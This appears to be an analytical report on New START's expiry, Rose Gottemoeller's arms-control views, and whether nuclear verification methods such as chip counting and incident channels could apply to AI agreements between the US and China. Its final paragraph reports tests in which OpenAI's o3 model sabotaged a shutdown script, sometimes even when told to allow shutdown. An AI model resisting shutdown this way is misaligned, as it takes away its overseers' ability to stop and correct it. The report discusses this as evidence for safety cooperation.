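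Billingslea has the stronger argument on this point. In September 2022 the United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum, so it would have had to give up another launcher for every tube it reopened. Planning could go ahead, but much of the physical work would have to wait. Still, a one-year delay looks acceptable on Gottemoeller's figures. She expects the worst of the Chinese threat in the mid-2030s, and notes that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, while China, even with 1,500 deployed, would have none in reserve. Billingslea spoke of "another year or more", however, and the delay would do more harm if the handshake kept being renewed.

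Eric Edelman and Franklin Miller, both former senior defence officials, objected to the whole approach in Foreign Affairs (2025). They expected no new treaty soon without a change of leaders in Moscow and Beijing. They argued that, historically, rivals have negotiated when the United States built up its forces, and never because it showed restraint or kept to outdated agreements. Morrison argued at the February hearing that Washington should ask for something in return for continuing the American limits, since Russia wanted them. He might have supported a one-year deal if Putin had agreed to negotiate a cap on all nuclear weapons.

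Gottemoeller also wants that cap and supports preparing to upload, but she disagrees about the order and would keep the limits while talks begin. She replied to critics who complained that New START left out shorter-range weapons that it was never designed to cover them and that blaming it for this was "a bit bizarre". The Senate had assigned those weapons to the next negotiation, and most of Russia's exotic systems appeared after the treaty took effect. This is a fair defence of the treaty but a less persuasive case for prolonging the limits, because Billingslea could answer that the Senate had asked for that next negotiation in 2010 and that fifteen years later it had produced no agreement.

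Gottemoeller and her opponents disagreed about the value of an unverified promise from Putin. She thought it might prevent a rapid Russian buildup, and that American satellites would detect a large one. Her opponents thought the promise would mainly restrain the United States. Russia's conduct since 2023 gives her view some support, but the treaty was still in force during those years, and nobody knows how much that affected Russia's conduct.

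### Expiry and after

Washington never formally answered the offer. Trump told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that "if it expires, it expires", and that he would get a better agreement. The treaty ended on 5 February. The same day, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. Trump then called publicly for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

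Gottemoeller welcomed that goal the next day but repeated that another year of limits would have bought time. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said later that month that he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to do so. The annual compliance reports stopped too, because the Senate's requirement lapsed with the treaty. NTI's *New START Has Expired* notes that Congress and the public lost a regular source of information on Russia's forces as a result.

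The better treaty has not followed. In August, after six months without limits, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the meeting might bring detailed talks closer, but he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with Washington alone or with China included, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

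## What she has said about AI, and how far the nuclear lessons carry over

Gottemoeller has said very little about AI in public. She has written one essay on how it could expose hidden nuclear forces and answered one question about it at a Senate hearing. Her other relevant remarks are about new technology in general. She appears never to have proposed a general AI treaty or an agreement on AI between the United States and Russia. People who apply the lessons of New START to AI are mostly drawing inferences she has not drawn.

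### Her remarks on new technology, 2011 to 2026

As assistant secretary of state, Gottemoeller gave two speeches on what the internet meant for arms control. The first, a Stanford lecture called *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud* (2011), was about how information technology could help governments verify treaties. The second, *From Telegraph to Twitter* (2012), was about diplomacy. When she worked on START I in Geneva in 1990, a delegate with secret and urgent business had to shout to Washington from a hot, cramped phone booth. In 2009 her delegation used email, and the two sides swapped drafts on CDs, sometimes passing them through the bars of a fence at night. She thought these tools did a lot to speed up the talks, though elsewhere she credits the deadline for their pace.

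Her bureau was also planning prize competitions for ideas such as phone apps for inspectors, and looking at projects in which ordinary citizens would help check a country's nuclear declarations. She did not mention AI in the 2012 speech, but one of her warnings applies to it. She said that the telegraph had left diplomats less time to think and the internet had cut that time further, and she cautioned that "just because we can go fast does not mean we always should."

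She later saw a danger in the kind of technology she had welcomed. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an essay for the Texas National Security Review, she argued that AI may make it impossible to hide nuclear weapons. Countries keep some of their weapons on submarines, or on launchers that move through forests, so that an enemy who strikes first cannot destroy them all. Commercial satellites can already photograph the same place several times a day, even in darkness or through cloud, and AI can sort the images quickly enough to help find a moving launcher. She expected Russian and Chinese mobile missiles to become impossible to hide in the foreseeable future, and thought new sensors might eventually find submarines too. She estimated that by the 2040s all the main nuclear powers would have lost the ability to hide their weapons, at roughly the same time.

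She was unsure how dangerous this would be. A country that can no longer hide its reserve weapons has to keep them ready for immediate launch or risk losing them. But if every country is equally exposed, none gains much by building more missiles, because an enemy could find the new ones too. She cited a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory review, which found that for every theory about the effects of such technologies, experts had proposed an opposite one. The worst period may be the transition, when one country can find its rivals' forces before they can find its own. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also think non-nuclear technologies could weaken a country's ability to retaliate, which might tempt an enemy to strike first in a crisis.

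Gottemoeller's hopes in 2011 and her fears in 2021 were about much the same capability. A satellite network that can find a mobile missile for an attacker can also find it for people checking compliance with a treaty.

None of this led her to propose limits on AI. In the essay she stressed the need to stay in the technological race. In *The Case Against a New Arms Race*, she advised Washington to modernise its nuclear forces as planned but put its "main emphasis" on new military technologies. In her written testimony of February 2026, she said nobody yet understood whether new technologies would disrupt or sustain nuclear stability, and that the United States should discuss them with its potential adversaries. At the hearing, only the senators mentioned AI by name. Gottemoeller said the United States must incorporate new technologies "judiciously" into its weapons. She seems to want the United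 States to compete and negotiate at the same time, as she does with nuclear weapons.

### What a human in the loop would have to do

Gottemoeller made her clearest remark about controlling AI at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in December 2025, where Senator Dave McCormick raised AI's growing military role. She recalled that Biden and Xi had agreed there should always be "a person in the loop" in nuclear command and control, according to *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks*, an Indian news agency report published by Morung Express. She called the agreement "an important step forward" but said diplomats still had to work out what it meant, because "technically it is a difficult matter to sort out".

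Biden and Xi had agreed to this in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller's version is broader because command and control also covers the warning systems, communications and planning that come before the decision, where AI is most likely to be useful.

When satellites and radars pick up a possible attack, software may discard the signals it classifies as sunlight, debris or a test launch. It may then estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land, and rank the president's options by their likely results. The president picks one, which satisfies the Lima statement. But the president cannot see an option that the software left off the list, and has no easy way to tell that a high-confidence warning is false. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States,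 so there is little time to check.

A stricter rule would put people at the earlier steps too. Since 2022, American policy has promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That is better, but someone still has to decide which actions are critical. If software discards thousands of harmless signals a day, no officer can review them all. An officer with 30 seconds to confirm a warning may approve whatever is on the screen. A workable rule might require a person to examine data from two independent sensors before a warning reaches the president.

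Keeping software out of the process could make accidents more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. People rightly cite this as an argument for human judgement, but better software might never have raised the alarm. In her essay, Gottemoeller points to work by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI could improve early warning and advise against a "defeatist view" of it.

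Others are more worried. Billingslea told the December hearing that China was moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming ones land. He thought this created a "hair trigger" and that AI could cause serious problems if humans did not fully control it. Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

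Neither government could easily check whether the other kept such a promise. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world, and the host could change the software after they left. The Lima statement had no verification provisions, but it is still useful as a shared starting point, especially if military staffs go on to compare their procedures.

### Her approach to rivals

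Gottemoeller has much more detailed ideas about negotiating on nuclear weapons. In *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), she argued for holding separate talks with Russia and China in parallel. China's arsenal, at about 600 warheads, is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia also insists that any talks including China must include Britain and France, which would make them very complicated. But she thinks the two sets of talks are linked, because she expects China to negotiate only if the United States is engaging Russia. Richard and Morrison preferred to bring both countries into one negotiation.

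In talks with China, Gottemoeller would start with risk reduction measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Beijing refuses to discuss limits on its forces, but she has found Chinese experts interested in talking about nuclear risks at Track 2 meetings, which are unofficial gatherings of experts and former officials. In her December testimony, she pointed to a Chinese government paper, published two weeks earlier, that for the first time showed some willingness to explore nuclear transparency. She admitted nobody yet knew what this meant. Her list of possible agreements for Trump and Xi included a risk reduction centre like those Washington and Moscow already have, and a ban on weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit before striking.

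Richard suggested that Washington could begin instead by asking whether China had learned the same lessons about operating very destructive weapons responsibly as the United States and Russia did during the Cold War. This approach may suit AI better than most nuclear precedents, because American and Chinese developers have to deal with similar technical failures.

Gottemoeller also wants a new joint verification experiment. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites, set up instruments and measured explosions together to clarify how each country could monitor a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. This time, the countries would measure subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and there would be no nuclear explosions. She wants to clarify which activities the current moratorium on testing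 permits. China could take part from the start, with Britain, France, India and Pakistan joining later.

An AI equivalent is easy to imagine, though she has not suggested one. American and Chinese engineers could each set up a data centre with an agreed set of chips and train a harmless model there. The other country's engineers would visit and try to work out how much computing the training took from power use and other outside measurements. Governments would then know whether such monitoring works before they relied on it in a treaty. They could do this without agreeing on any limits, though each side would want to use ordinary equipment to avoid revealing secrets.

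In an October 2025 Financial Times article, she called for the United States and Russia to lead the way in banning nuclear-armed drones. In her February testimony, she also mentioned a wider ban on putting nuclear weapons on short- and intermediate-range missiles, which she sees as a longer-term goal that would have to include many other countries. The drone proposal is closer to AI than most of her nuclear work, because drones increasingly fly themselves. But her proposed ban depends on what a drone carries, so inspectors would not have to judge how autonomous its software is. This might be a good model for AI agreements, since a rule against one dangerous use is easier to define than a limit on AI in general.

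### What Washington and Beijing have done

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI has so far followed roughly the order Gottemoeller recommends for nuclear talks with China, although there is no sign that she influenced it. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and then proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. nuclear-news' *US proposes AI alert system with China* (2026) cites experts who suggest the system could cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and major failures of AI models. After Trump and Xi met later that month, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

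This resembles the notifications that the United States and Russia exchanged under New START, and it could help in the same way. If an AI system in one country broke into another country's power grid without orders, a quick message might persuade the victim that it was not under attack. But a New START notification covered a defined event, such as moving a missile, and the other side could often check it by satellite. "Serious incident" is a much vaguer term. A government might also hesitate to report one, because the report would reveal what its systems can do and how they fail.

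Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. On its face, the agreement Bessent described goes well beyond Lima, because it covers all military decisions made with AI, not only nuclear ones. The problem Gottemoeller described in 2025 is now larger, since diplomats would have to define human involvement for everything from missile defence to supply convoys.

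### What inspectors could count

An agreement limiting AI would need something to measure, and chips are the most obvious candidate. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a developer needs a great many of them to train a leading model. A data centre with 100,000 such chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so its buildings and cooling equipment are usually visible in satellite images.

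An AI agreement could borrow New START's methods. Each country would declare its large data centres and give every advanced chip a unique identifier in a shared database. Inspectors would visit at short notice, check a sample of the chips and compare the site's records with its power use. They could also calculate the most training a site could do. In 90 days, 100,000 chips can provide at most 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 90), so a developer could not secretly do a larger training run there. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers, and AI inspectors likewise would not need to see the model itself.

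It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, because a company can use the same ones to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A developer could also split a large training run among several smaller sites, or use undeclared chips bought before the agreement.

The finished model, stored as a long list of numbers called weights, is much harder to monitor than the chips. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. New START's records worked because a missile can be in only one place at a time, but copying a model leaves the original where it was, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

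Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on computing. If developers halve every year the computing needed for a particular ability, a task that takes 216 million chip-hours now will take 27 million in three years, or 12,500 chips running for 90 days. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same ability, and the smaller sites needed would be easier to hide. By contrast, New START's limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same thing in 2026 as in 2011.

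Another difference is that the American and Russian governments owned the weapons they declared, while private companies build most advanced AI. These companies would worry about foreign inspectors learning trade secrets, much as New START's negotiators had to reconcile the need for proof with the need for secrecy. This obstacle looks manageable, since international inspectors have visited private chemical plants for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

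The most important difference may be how small a violation can be and still matter. A few hidden warheads would have changed very little under New START, but one hidden training run might produce the most capable model in the world. Verification of an AI agreement would therefore need to detect smaller violations than New START's did, with weaker tools.

### The charge that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say China wants an agreement because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that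 China, which is behind in AI, would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

They also argue that nobody could verify an agreement, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, neither model weights nor the hours that chips run are suitable for inspections or ceilings. (Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument, and the authors edited it.) They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and develop their own AI as fast as possible.

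Dodge and Hochberg are mostly right about weights and about the many uses of one model. They go too far on chip-hours, since anyone who can count the chips in a building can work out the most computing it can provide. Their own policy also needs this kind of counting, because they want strict controls on chips already in circulation. Yet they describe how leaky today's controls are. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over allegedly misreporting the destination of servers with restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If better policing could fix this, it could also help verify a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that export controls do not need China's consent.

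Their point about China's lag depends on their point about cheating. If both countries kept to a freeze, the United States would stay ahead. China would gain only if it cheated without being caught or caught up in ways the agreement did not cover, such as copying American models.

Gottemoeller has not answered them, but she has answered similar complaints about Russia. She accepts that Russia has cheated "in an egregious way". The United States discovered through monitoring that Russia was testing a missile banned by an earlier treaty, and withdrew from that treaty in 2019. Agreements also give each side the right to demand an explanation when something looks wrong. This is a good answer where cheating is visible, so it works better for large data centres than for copied weights. It does not address another of Dodge and Hochberg's complaints, that a country obeying a treaty learns less about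 the restricted weapons than a rival that secretly keeps working on them.

At the February hearing, Morrison quoted the strategist Fred Iklé's question, "After detection, what?" He argued that a treaty restrains a rival only if the other side can respond quickly to a violation. With AI, the United States might respond by resuming its own large training runs. But these take months, and the cheater would already have its model, so any serious limit on AI would need a response prepared in advance.

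Less ambitious agreements avoid much of this problem. Péczeli (2024) argues in the Washington Quarterly that arms control can help manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but cannot limit their development. An incident channel would help manage competition without limiting development. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than without a channel, provided it did not treat silence as proof that nothing had happened. Dodge and Hochberg give both countries a reason to use one. They cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. A system that behaved like this outside a test could endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals.
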